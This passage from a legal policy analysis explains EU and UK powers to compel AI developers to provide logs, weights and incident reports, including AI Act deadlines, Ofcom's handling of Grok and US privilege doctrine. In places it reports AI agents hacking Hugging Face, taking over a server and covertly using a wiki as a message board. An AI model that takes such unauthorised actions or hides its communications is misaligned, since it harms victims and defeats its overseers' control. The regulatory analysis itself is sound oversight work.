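- how the company stops people, or AI systems, from stealing the model, including through physical security
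- how much access it gives to outside evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how it monitors use of a model after release

A second set of requests asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

Answers to these questions would help the AI Office understand how a company runs its security, but not which servers an agent had entered on July 11. The Commission hasn't published the deadlines. By October 11 it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). At least some answers therefore arrived within 48 days. Arab48 describes them as replies about safety and security, though the figure of 30 matches the copyright requests.

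On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the story, says the AI Office had asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It isn't clear whether these requests were new, since Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as the August questions.

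If the Commission investigates the incidents themselves, it could start with how the companies searched for them. Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The search terms and the list of runs that Anthropic couldn't check would show how likely it is that the company missed other cases.

#### Whether a company has to answer

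Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under other parts of EU law, a company can ignore a simple request, but not one the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq explains that this distinction now applies to the AI systems the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot built by the company that made the underlying model. A company that answers a simple request can still be fined for a misleading reply.

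Article 91 makes no such distinction for models. The provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it under Article 101 for failing to do so. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first. A model provider is therefore legally required to answer the first request, but in practice it may be able to ignore it without being fined. During an incident, the Commission could avoid the delay of a second request by stating in the first that Article 91 makes an answer compulsory and that it will not send a reminder.

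The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, many times what an American agency could obtain under the Defense Production Act. But a fine punishes a refusal months later and doesn't let officials collect the logs themselves.

By mid-October the Commission had not announced any breaches or fines. It said the rules had already made providers hand over information, but Regnier declined to give details to the news agency AFP, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express.

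### The duty to report serious incidents

Article 55 requires a provider of a systemic-risk model to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". This duty falls on the company whose model caused the harm, whereas CIRCIA requires the victim to report and often places no reporting duty on the developer.

"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The numbers are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter deals with incident reports, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes. The time runs from the moment the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

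| Type of harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

While an incident continues, the provider updates its report at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident ends. The provider also has to keep the information it gathered for at least five years. According to act legal, the Commission is concerned that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily overwritten by the time the provider notices the incident. The Commission therefore expects providers to track this information continuously.

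OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on July 20, so the Code would have required a report by July 25. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by August 12. If the five-day limit had applied to that breach, a report would have been due by August 17, 24 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. However, that report would have gone to EU authorities in Brussels.

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face incident quickly. Officials said on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI therefore informed the Commission on July 20 or 21, well within the five days and before the Commission had the power to fine it.

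#### Who has signed

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI (X in Soares's list) signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines. Meta hasn't signed. It still has to report under Article 55, but if it reported a cyber breach after 12 days, the Commission would have to argue that the delay was "undue".

#### What companies have left out

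It is still unclear which incidents signatories must report. In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, in ways the company hadn't intended. Independent security researchers made this public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had carried out harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it couldn't confirm the rest. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report with the AI Office (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

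In another case, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language wiki into a message board. Euractiv says OpenAI didn't report this, while TNW cites the Commission as saying it did. OpenAI may have reported it late, which would explain both accounts. TNW notes that nothing was stolen from the wiki and no measurable harm has been demonstrated. The Code's deadlines depend on harm, so no reporting deadline clearly applies when an agent does something alarming but harmless.

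Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but future ones may not be. Harmless incidents matter to officials because they can precede harmful ones. OpenAI's agents used RubyGems about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. An early report could have led someone to ask the company how its agents were communicating, and the answer might have revealed the message boards.

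The AI Office can also hear of such cases through its confidential channel for whistleblowers and through complaints about a provider from companies that build products on its model. If an engineer reports that colleagues have found a strange server connection, for example, the Commission has something specific to ask about.

### Source code and inspections for AI systems

The Act treats a model and a product built on it differently. National market surveillance authorities, which check the safety of products, supervise most high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or to operate critical infrastructure. Article 74 gives them full access to the provider's documentation and to the data used to train and test the system, as far as their work requires it. They can obtain the source code only by making a reasoned request. They must need the code to judge whether the system meets the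 Act's requirements, and tests and audits based on other material must "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Authorities can demand the source code of a high-risk system only as a last resort, but Article 92 lists source code as an ordinary means of examining a general-purpose model, so the AI Office does not have to exhaust other means first. Suppose an AI agent in a hospital gives dangerous dosing advice. The national authority would have to work through the documents and tests before it could read the agent's code. If the underlying model were classified as posing systemic risk, the AI Office could seek access to it at once on that ground. The national authority can ask the AI Office for help with the model, but the Act's original text gives the AI Office up to 30 days to respond. Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

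The AI Office has stronger powers over some AI systems than over models. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added Article 75a, which lets the Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people there, as Mondaq explains. These powers cover AI systems made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and systems built into the largest online platforms. ChatGPT is one example, so an official who learns that its agent feature has damaged someone's computers could send inspectors to OpenAI's European offices. If the agent was running in an internal test, the company's first objection would again be that the research exemption applies.

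### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services that carry other people's content. Its strongest rules apply to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Those rules cover an AI service if it is part of a designated platform, as Grok is on X, or if the Commission designates the service itself. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold. An official should check that a designation is in force before relying on it.

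| Tool | AI Act, general-purpose models | DSA, designated services |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | To the provider | To the provider, and to others in business who may know of a suspected infringement |
| Inspection of premises | None | Yes, including copies of records and explanations from staff |
| Algorithms | Access to the model, for an evaluation | Access to databases and algorithms, with explanations |
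| Retention order | None expressly | Yes |
| Penalty for withholding information | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover |

Daily penalties suit an emergency better than a single large fine because the total owed grows each day a company fails to respond. The DSA also lets the Commission question a supplier or contractor, which may hold records that the platform lacks.

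The Commission used the retention power after Grok generated sexualized images of real people, including children, at the request of users on X. On January 8, 2026, it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms, so the Commission's lawyers had a text ready. A formal investigation followed on January 26. (Ofcom, the British regulator, was dealing with Grok under its own law.)

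The order runs for almost a year, compared with 90 days for an American preservation letter, and covers the company's own documents as well as customers' data. It expires on December 31, so the Commission will have to extend it if it still needs the material after that.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) would have been of little use in July, because agents that break into another company's servers aren't spreading content on a platform, and OpenAI's internal research isn't an online service. The DSA is useful when a chatbot harms people in public view.

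### Faster notices from cybersecurity and finance rules

Two other EU laws require notices within hours, though neither was written for AI developers.

| Law | First notice | Later reports | When it covers an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (cybersecurity in important sectors) | 24 hours after learning of a significant incident | 72 hours, then a final report within a month | If it counts as a cloud or data-center provider, or belongs to another listed sector, and is at least medium-sized |
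| Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA (finance) | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | 72 hours after the first notice, then a final report within a month | Indirectly, if it supplies a bank, insurer or other financial firm; directly, if EU supervisors designate it as critical |

A developer that rents out access to its models could count as a cloud provider under NIS2, depending on how it runs the service. An incident can count as significant because it could cause considerable damage to other people, not only to the company. If OpenAI were covered, it might have had to give notice of the July 5 takeover of its server within 24 hours, by July 6, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI could argue that an internal research server wasn't part of the covered service.

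Under DORA, the financial firm sends the incident notice, and its contract must require the supplier to help with the incident. The EU's financial supervisors can also demand information from suppliers they designate as critical and inspect their premises. The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Like American bank examiners, the supervisors may obtain more information through a cloud host than by approaching the developer.

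### Secrecy, and evidence that sits in the United States

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only strictly necessary data, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These limits also apply to outside experts. A developer that objects to a request for every transcript will probably rely on the "strictly necessary" limit.

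Unlike a confidentiality request under section 705, Article 78 doesn't have to prevent authorities from warning other victims, because it leaves them free to exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission can also share confidential material with regulators outside the EU if it has a suitable confidentiality agreement with them. Without one, it might be unable to pass OpenAI's answers to Australia.

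If a case leads to a fine, the European Commission's implementing rules normally let the accused provider's outside lawyers and technical experts see the whole file without redactions. Any company that volunteers documents for the proceedings, including a victim, agrees to this. The experts must keep the contents secret, even from their client, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. Hugging Face might still prefer to remove live credentials from its logs before handing them over.

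Most of the evidence about American models is in the United States, along with the engineers who understand it. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the technical documentation and responds to the AI Office. The representative is unlikely to hold agent transcripts and almost certainly doesn't hold weights. The provider is legally required to produce both, wherever it stores them, but EU inspectors can't enter a building in San Francisco or compel anyone there to give an interview. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff, but interviewing engineers in California depends on the company's cooperation.

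If a request covers customers' conversations, American law may obstruct even a willing company, as it may with an eight-hour e-Evidence order. Export controls can also delay access to the model. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after US export control orders, and an EU official told AFP that this could happen again. An evaluation under Article 92 may therefore need the US government's permission as well as an EU order.

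Politics adds to the difficulty. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, as Soares reports. A request for information under Article 91 is much less provocative than a fine, so the Commission can make such requests often. But developers know that fining them for not complying would have political consequences for the EU.

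The AI Office also has to be able to analyze what it receives. It employs around 125 people, and in July it announced 38 more posts to monitor AI companies. Benifei has said that this is nowhere near enough. The office can call on the 60 experts of the scientific panel, and the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise. Those environments would speed up evaluations once the AI Office has access, but they can't shorten the wait for an American export license.

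## United Kingdom information notices

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the expertise to test advanced AI models, but it works under voluntary agreements and can't make a developer hand anything over. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute had no regulatory power and that its researchers received no information about how developers train the leading models. In July the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, called for a regulator that could compel access to models, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

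Voluntary access can disappear quickly. In September the AI Security Institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

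Several proposals in Parliament would go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for the institute. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would ban superintelligent AI and monitor the resources developers could use to build it. The bill lacks government support, and bills of this kind rarely become law without it. The government has instead added an AI clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament was still considering in early December. Until a new power takes effect, officials have to rely on the powers of regulators responsible for privacy, online content, network security or company takeovers.

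### The Information Commissioner's notices

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and has the clearest emergency deadline. Under section 142 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send an information notice to a controller (an organization that decides how and why to use personal data) or a processor (one that handles the data on a controller's behalf). When investigating a suspected breach of the law, the Commissioner can also send one to anybody else, so a developer can receive a notice even if it denies being either.

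An ordinary notice can't require an answer until the time for an appeal has run out, normally 28 days, and an appeal suspends the duty to answer until the tribunal decides. The Commissioner can avoid both delays by stating that the information is needed urgently and giving reasons. The recipient then has at least 24 hours to answer. It can ask a court to remove the statement of urgency or allow more time, but must meet the deadline unless the court agrees.

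An urgent notice could read:

"The Commissioner is investigating a suspected failure to keep personal data secure. By 15:00 on Friday, state which of your systems made the connections in Annex A and which personal data they copied, and provide the matching logs. The Commissioner considers this urgent because the connections may still be active and the people affected have not yet been able to protect themselves."

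The Commissioner has two other notices. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the interview notice.

| Notice | What it requires | Shortest urgent deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Information or documents | 24 hours |
| Assessment notice | Access to premises, documents, equipment and staff | 7 days, or no minimum if the Commissioner also suspects a breach or an offense |
| Interview notice | A current or former manager or employee attends and answers questions | 24 hours |

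The exception that allows an immediate assessment doesn't cover homes. The 2025 Act also made clear that the Commissioner can use an information notice to demand documents, which in an AI incident means getting the logs themselves and not only a description of them. The Act also lets the Commissioner make a company commission a report from an approved expert, who can explain logs that the Commissioner's staff can't interpret.

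If a company ignores an information notice, the Commissioner can ask a court to order it to respond. The Commissioner can also fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Destroying the requested information to keep it from the Commissioner is a crime punishable by a fine. But a company has a defense if it can prove it would have destroyed the information without the notice. A developer whose logs expire automatically after 30 days might rely on that defense, so a notice is a poor substitute for a preservation order. The official should ask for the logs themselves within 24 hours, and separately ask the developer to turn off automatic deletion.

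#### Testing the limit to personal data

The Commissioner can use these notices only for data protection purposes. How far that goes in an AI incident depends on what the agent touched:

- **Patient records.** If an agent entered a British health portal and copied patients' records, the Commissioner could question both the health service and the developer. Notices could cover how the agent got in, what it copied and where it sent the data.
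- **Stolen credentials.** Account names and passwords are often personal data. After the July attack, the Commissioner could have asked OpenAI whether its agents had copied British users' details from Hugging Face, if there were grounds to suspect a breach of UK law. A question about whether the same model could attack a power grid would have been much harder to justify.
- **Industrial equipment.** If an agent opened a valve at a water plant and touched no personal data, the Commissioner would have no basis for a notice.

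A copy of the weights would rarely be necessary for any of these purposes. If the Commissioner suspected that a model had memorized personal data, supervised tests would usually show whether it had.

UK data protection law can apply to a foreign company that offers services to people in the UK or monitors their behavior. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal held that it could apply to Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company. But a British court would struggle to enforce an order against a company with no staff or assets in the UK, and American law may prevent a provider from disclosing customers' conversations. An agreement between the UK and US governments lets British investigators of serious crimes send a judge's order directly to an American provider, but a civil regulator can't use it.

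### Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

Ofcom, the communications regulator, can use the Online Safety Act 2023 to investigate AI that harms people through an online service. Under section 100, it can issue a notice demanding any information it needs for its online safety work, and there is no minimum response time. Ofcom can send the notice to the service or to anyone else who appears to have the information. It could therefore demand information from the developer of a model that a social network uses, even if the developer has no duties under the Act.

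Ofcom can also:

- watch a demonstration or test of a service's systems remotely, after at least seven days' notice
- require a report from a skilled person, an outside expert whom the service has to pay
- enter business premises after seven days' notice, or sooner with a warrant
- carry out an audit, starting at least 28 days after giving notice

These powers suit an inquiry into a service's safeguards, but in the first week only the written notice and the warrant are likely to produce much information.

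Ofcom can make a regulated service name a senior manager who is responsible for answering an information notice. If the company commits an offense by failing to answer, the manager can be guilty too, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Destroying the information Ofcom asked for is also an offense. Ofcom can also fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The personal risk of prosecution may get a faster answer than a fine the company would pay months later.

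#### The Grok images

Ofcom's response to the sexualized images that Grok produced on X in January 2026 gives a rare set of dates for a regulator dealing with an AI system in public view:

- **January 5:** Ofcom made urgent contact with X and gave it until January 9 to explain how it was protecting users in the UK.
- **January 9:** X replied by the deadline, and Ofcom began an expedited assessment of the evidence.
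- **January 12:** Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X.
- **January 15:** Ofcom said that X had reported new measures to stop people from using the Grok account to make intimate images. The investigation continued.
- **February 3:** The Information Commissioner opened investigations into X and xAI, Grok's developer, over their use of personal data.

Ofcom received an answer in four days and opened a formal investigation in seven. It publicly described its first approach as urgent contact, not as an information notice, so the dates are better evidence of how fast a company replies under public pressure than of how the statutory power performs. Ofcom had an advantage that officials lacked in July, because anybody could see the images and knew which service had produced them. Explaining safeguards also takes less time than searching petabytes of old agent runs.

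The Online Safety Act has no general equivalent of the European Commission's retention order to X. Ofcom can require services to retain data when a coroner is investigating a child's death, which could matter if a chatbot had encouraged a suicide.

#### Which AI services the Act covers

Whether the Act covers an AI product depends on how people use it, not on how capable the model is.

| AI service | Covered by the Act's safety duties? |
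|---|---|
| Chatbot or image generator built into a social network, such as Grok on X | Yes, as part of the network |
| Site where users make chatbots for other users | Yes |
| Chatbot that searches several websites or databases | Yes, as a search service |
| Service that generates and displays pornographic images | Yes, including a duty to check users' ages |
| Standalone chatbot that talks to one user and does none of these things | No, unless ministers extend the Act |
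| Developer's internal test, or a model that a business uses through an API | Generally no |

De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots* that the House of Lords backed a government amendment in March allowing ministers to amend the Online Safety Act to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content. Ministers would first consult, and both Houses would have to approve the regulations. According to Westminster Brief, a minister later told the Commons that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government power to bring unregulated chatbots into the Online Safety Act's scope. An official dealing with a standalone chatbot would need to check whether those regulations are in force. Even if they are, they would not help with an agent that broke into a company's servers.

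The Act covers foreign services with enough links to the UK, but Ofcom has trouble enforcing notices abroad. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 for not answering its requests. The site had already sued Ofcom in the United States.

### Network security rules and the new Bill

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 are a better fit for incidents in which an agent attacks computers. They cover operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and health, as well as online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers. Each sector has its own regulator, and the Information Commissioner supervises the digital companies. A regulator can send an information notice to find out whether an event harmed, or could have harmed, the security of a covered system. The regulations set no minimum response time.

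Covered companies already have to report some incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an initial notice within 24 hours, followed by a full report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both would go to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. The present rules cover only incidents that have an actual adverse effect. The Bill would also cover incidents that could have one, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*.

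The Bill would extend regulation to data centers above certain sizes and to medium-sized and large managed service providers, which run other companies' IT systems. It would apply to companies that provide these services in the UK even if they are established elsewhere, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

Suppose a managed service provider uses an AI agent to maintain a hospital's servers and learns at 9 am on Monday that the agent has disabled several of them. The provider would have to submit the initial notice by 9 am on Tuesday and the full report by 9 am on Thursday. It would probably have a record of the agent's commands. A data center operator would know much less, because it may supply only the building, power and cooling. It could identify the customer renting the machines but might have no access to the agent's transcripts.

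#### Whether a model developer is caught

Neither the 2018 regulations nor the Bill's list of new sectors names AI developers. A developer could be covered in one of three ways:

- **Cloud provider.** As under the EU's NIS2 Directive, a developer that sells access to its models could already count as one. Small firms are exempt.
- **Managed service provider.** Under the Bill, this might cover a developer whose agents continuously manage customers' IT systems. Selling a chatbot wouldn't be enough.
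- **Critical supplier.** The Bill would let regulators designate companies whose failure could seriously disrupt essential services. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that this could include a foreign developer whose model an energy company uses.

The critical supplier route is the most promising for a developer that many essential services depend on, but a regulator would have to designate the company first. Starting that process during an incident would waste time, so regulators should identify beforehand which models hospitals and power companies rely on. Even after designation, the ordinary reporting duties would concern the security of the service supplied, so a developer could argue that they don't cover an internal research run like the one in July.

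#### The AI clause

On October 19 the government tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the power would not be ready to use when the Bill became law.

Smith says the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for refusal. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes it as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. His company monitors its own agents, and he thinks the clause is too narrow because reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When MPs debated the Bill on November 24, one asked for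 an example of what the clause would capture. The minister couldn't immediately give one and said he might have to write to the MP.

The trigger could be hard to meet in a case like July's, when even OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were responsible. If the regulations required officials to show a loss of control before asking questions, they couldn't ask for the information they would need to show it. A reasonable suspicion that an AI agent was involved would be a better test.

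The regulations will also have to specify who must respond. A week before the government tabled the amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute warned that incident reporting might apply only to victims and not to AI companies, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. CIRCIA has the same weakness, because it requires reports only from the victims of an incident.

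Smith objects that regulation could delay Britain's access to American models, on which it depends. She cites research by the Center for Governance on AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States. This objection is stronger against compulsory testing before release than against a duty to hand over logs after an incident, because that duty wouldn't delay a launch.

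The House of Lords was due to consider the Commons' changes on December 7. At the start of the month, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. British officials can't yet serve a notice under the Commons' changes or such an agreement.

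### Investment-screening notices

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, and if necessary block, takeovers and other deals that may threaten national security. Under section 19, ministers can issue a notice requiring any person to provide information needed for this work. The Act sets no minimum time for responding. Ministers can also summon witnesses. Anyone who ignores a notice without a reasonable excuse, or deliberately destroys the information, commits an offense.

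The notice has to serve a function under the Act, which nearly always means assessing or policing a deal. The Act applies to an asset when somebody gains a right or interest in it. An AI agent that breaks into a website gains neither, and nor does a thief who steals weights, even though the weights may well be a "qualifying asset", a term that includes information with economic value.

The power becomes useful if an incident and a deal overlap. If a foreign company were buying a British developer whose agents had just escaped a test environment, ministers could ask for the logs to judge whether the buyer could exploit the same weakness. They could also approve the deal on condition that the developer reported future incidents. An official who used the possibility of a future deal as a pretext for an urgent demand would invite a legal challenge and lose more time than the notice saved.

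### Comparing the UK powers

The response times below are legal minimums and don't include time for drafting, court action or analysis. Where the entry is "No minimum", the regulator still has to allow a reasonable time.

| Power | Trigger | Who can receive it | Shortest response time | Logs and weights | Developer based abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's request | None | Any developer willing to cooperate | None; an answer is voluntary | Whatever the developer agrees to | Yes, by agreement |
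| Commissioner's information notice | A data protection purpose; for outsiders, usually a suspected breach | Controllers, processors and others with relevant information | 24 hours | Logs linked to personal data; a copy of weights is unlikely | Yes, if UK data protection law applies, but hard to enforce |
| Commissioner's assessment notice | Checking compliance with data protection law | Controllers and processors | No minimum in urgent cases of suspected breach; otherwise 7 days | Logs, and possibly supervised access to a model | Mainly useful at UK premises |
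| Commissioner's interview notice | A suspected breach or offense | Current and former managers and staff | 24 hours | What people know about them | Hard to enforce |
| Ofcom's information notice | Ofcom's online safety work | Online services and others with relevant information | No minimum; 7 days for remote viewing | Logs of the service; a copy of weights is unlikely | Yes, if the service has UK links, but hard to enforce |
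| Network security notice | Checking security or an incident | Covered operators and digital companies | No minimum | Relevant logs; weights only in unusual cases, such as theft | Only if it provides a covered service in the UK |
| Proposed AI clause | An incident caused by loss of oversight or control of an AI agent | For regulations to settle | For regulations to settle | For regulations to settle | Yes, on Smith's reading |
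| Investment-screening notice | Assessing or policing a deal | Any person with relevant information | No minimum | Either, if the deal makes it necessary | Yes, if it has a sufficient link to the UK or the deal |

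## When a developer objects, delays or answers wrongly

A developer that resists a demand will usually give one of seven reasons: the demand is too broad, the agency has no power to make it, or the material is privileged, a trade secret, private to its users, stored abroad or technically impossible to retrieve. Some objections are sound, and an official who recognizes a sound one early can change the demand instead of losing weeks in court. Most of the tests below come from US courts, because many of the leading developers are American.

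### Too broad, or outside the agency's power

In *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against two newspaper companies that had refused to give a federal agency their wage records. It held that an agency needs neither a specific charge nor the probable cause required for a warrant to demand records. The law must authorize the inquiry, the records must be relevant to it, and the description of them must be "adequate, but not excessive". Lawyers often quote a similar test from the Court's decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which requires that the inquiry be within the agency's authority, the demand not be too indefinite, and the information be reasonably relevant.

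Agencies can pass these tests fairly easily. Before 1946 the Court had enforced a subpoena for copies of all of a company's letters, telegrams and account books over 15 months. In 1924 it rejected the FTC's claim to unlimited access to tobacco companies' papers, which the FTC wanted to search in the hope of finding a violation. A request for six days of network logs matching a list of addresses is far narrower than the subpoena the Court enforced. A developer would be right to object to a request for "everything about your agents", which is closer to the claim the Court rejected.

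A company that thinks a demand is too broad should first ask the agency to narrow it. The two salt producers in *Morton Salt* never did, and the Supreme Court said judges may expect a company to make reasonable efforts with the agency before objecting in court. The official should therefore offer a call on the day the demand goes out and record the company's response. If the company ignores the offer, it will have a weaker case in court.

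The newspapers in *Oklahoma Press* also argued that the wage law didn't cover them. The Supreme Court still let the agency have the records to find out whether they were covered. An agency therefore doesn't have to prove that a developer is covered, or that its agents were responsible, before asking questions.

The inquiry needs a purpose that the agency's statute allows. The developer's best objection is often that it lacks one, because no US statute was written for AI incidents in general. The official can test this objection by writing one sentence that connects each item demanded to a function the agency already has. If nobody can write that sentence, the objection is probably sound, and another agency should send the demand.

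### Privileged, or a trade secret

In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An automatic software log is not a communication with a lawyer, and emailing it to one doesn't make it privileged. A report that the company's lawyers commissioned after the incident may well be privileged. The official should leave that report aside, ask for the logs and access to the engineers who know them, and request a list of anything the company is withholding.

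A company can't refuse to produce records on the ground that they would incriminate it. According to the Supreme Court in *Oklahoma Press*, an officer who holds the company's records can't refuse on that ground either. An engineer whom the agency questions about their own conduct still has the right to stay silent.

Trade secrets get more protection, but mostly after the agency has received them. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, decided in 1984, a pesticide maker objected to the way the Environmental Protection Agency used and disclosed its test data. The Court held that trade secrets can be property, which the government can't take without paying. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data:

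| Date of submission | What the law promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company received adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Confidentiality only within stated limits | No, if the agency kept to those limits |

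An official should therefore be careful about promising secrecy. If the agency promises to keep a list of network addresses confidential and then sends it to other victims, the developer could have a claim it wouldn't otherwise have. It is better to quote the statute's confidentiality rule in the demand and say which items the agency may need to share.

A developer that objects in order to protect a secret also has to explain what the secret is. xAI sued to block a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, so a higher court could still disagree (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

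In *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, Hattingh (2026) explains that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details, such as a recipe, than for general descriptions. An official can ask the developer to mark each field it considers secret and explain how a competitor could use it. A method of filtering training data may well qualify, but the time at which an agent contacted a hospital's server almost certainly won't. Hattingh also concedes that disclosure to regulators alone might serve some of the public interest behind the California law. This supports demanding the information confidentially, because the agency can then learn what it needs without giving the secret to competitors.

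### User privacy and the OpenAI log litigation

The best evidence of how US courts treat privacy objections to AI logs comes from the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The court now handles it together with similar claims from other publishers and authors. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT conversations so they could see how the system used their work.

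- **May 13, 2025:** Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.
- **September 26, 2025:** OpenAI's duty to go on keeping new logs ended after 136 days. It still had to keep what it had already saved under the order.
- **October 2025:** OpenAI changed its position on a sample of 20 million conversations. The plaintiffs had originally sought 120 million and the two sides had agreed on 20 million, according to Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). OpenAI now wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.
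- **November 12, 2025:** OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider an order for the whole sample. It said it knew of no court that had ordered "wholesale production of personal information at this scale", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported. Wang refused, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*.
- **January 5, 2026:** District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).
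- **March 9, 2026:** Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before it installed a filter against copying protected text. She also ordered parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Wang accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that three safeguards protected it well enough. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists them: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a court order limiting what the plaintiffs could do with the data. An agency can offer the same three safeguards on the first day by asking for logs from one account or a few days, letting the developer remove names that don't matter, and restricting who reads the files.

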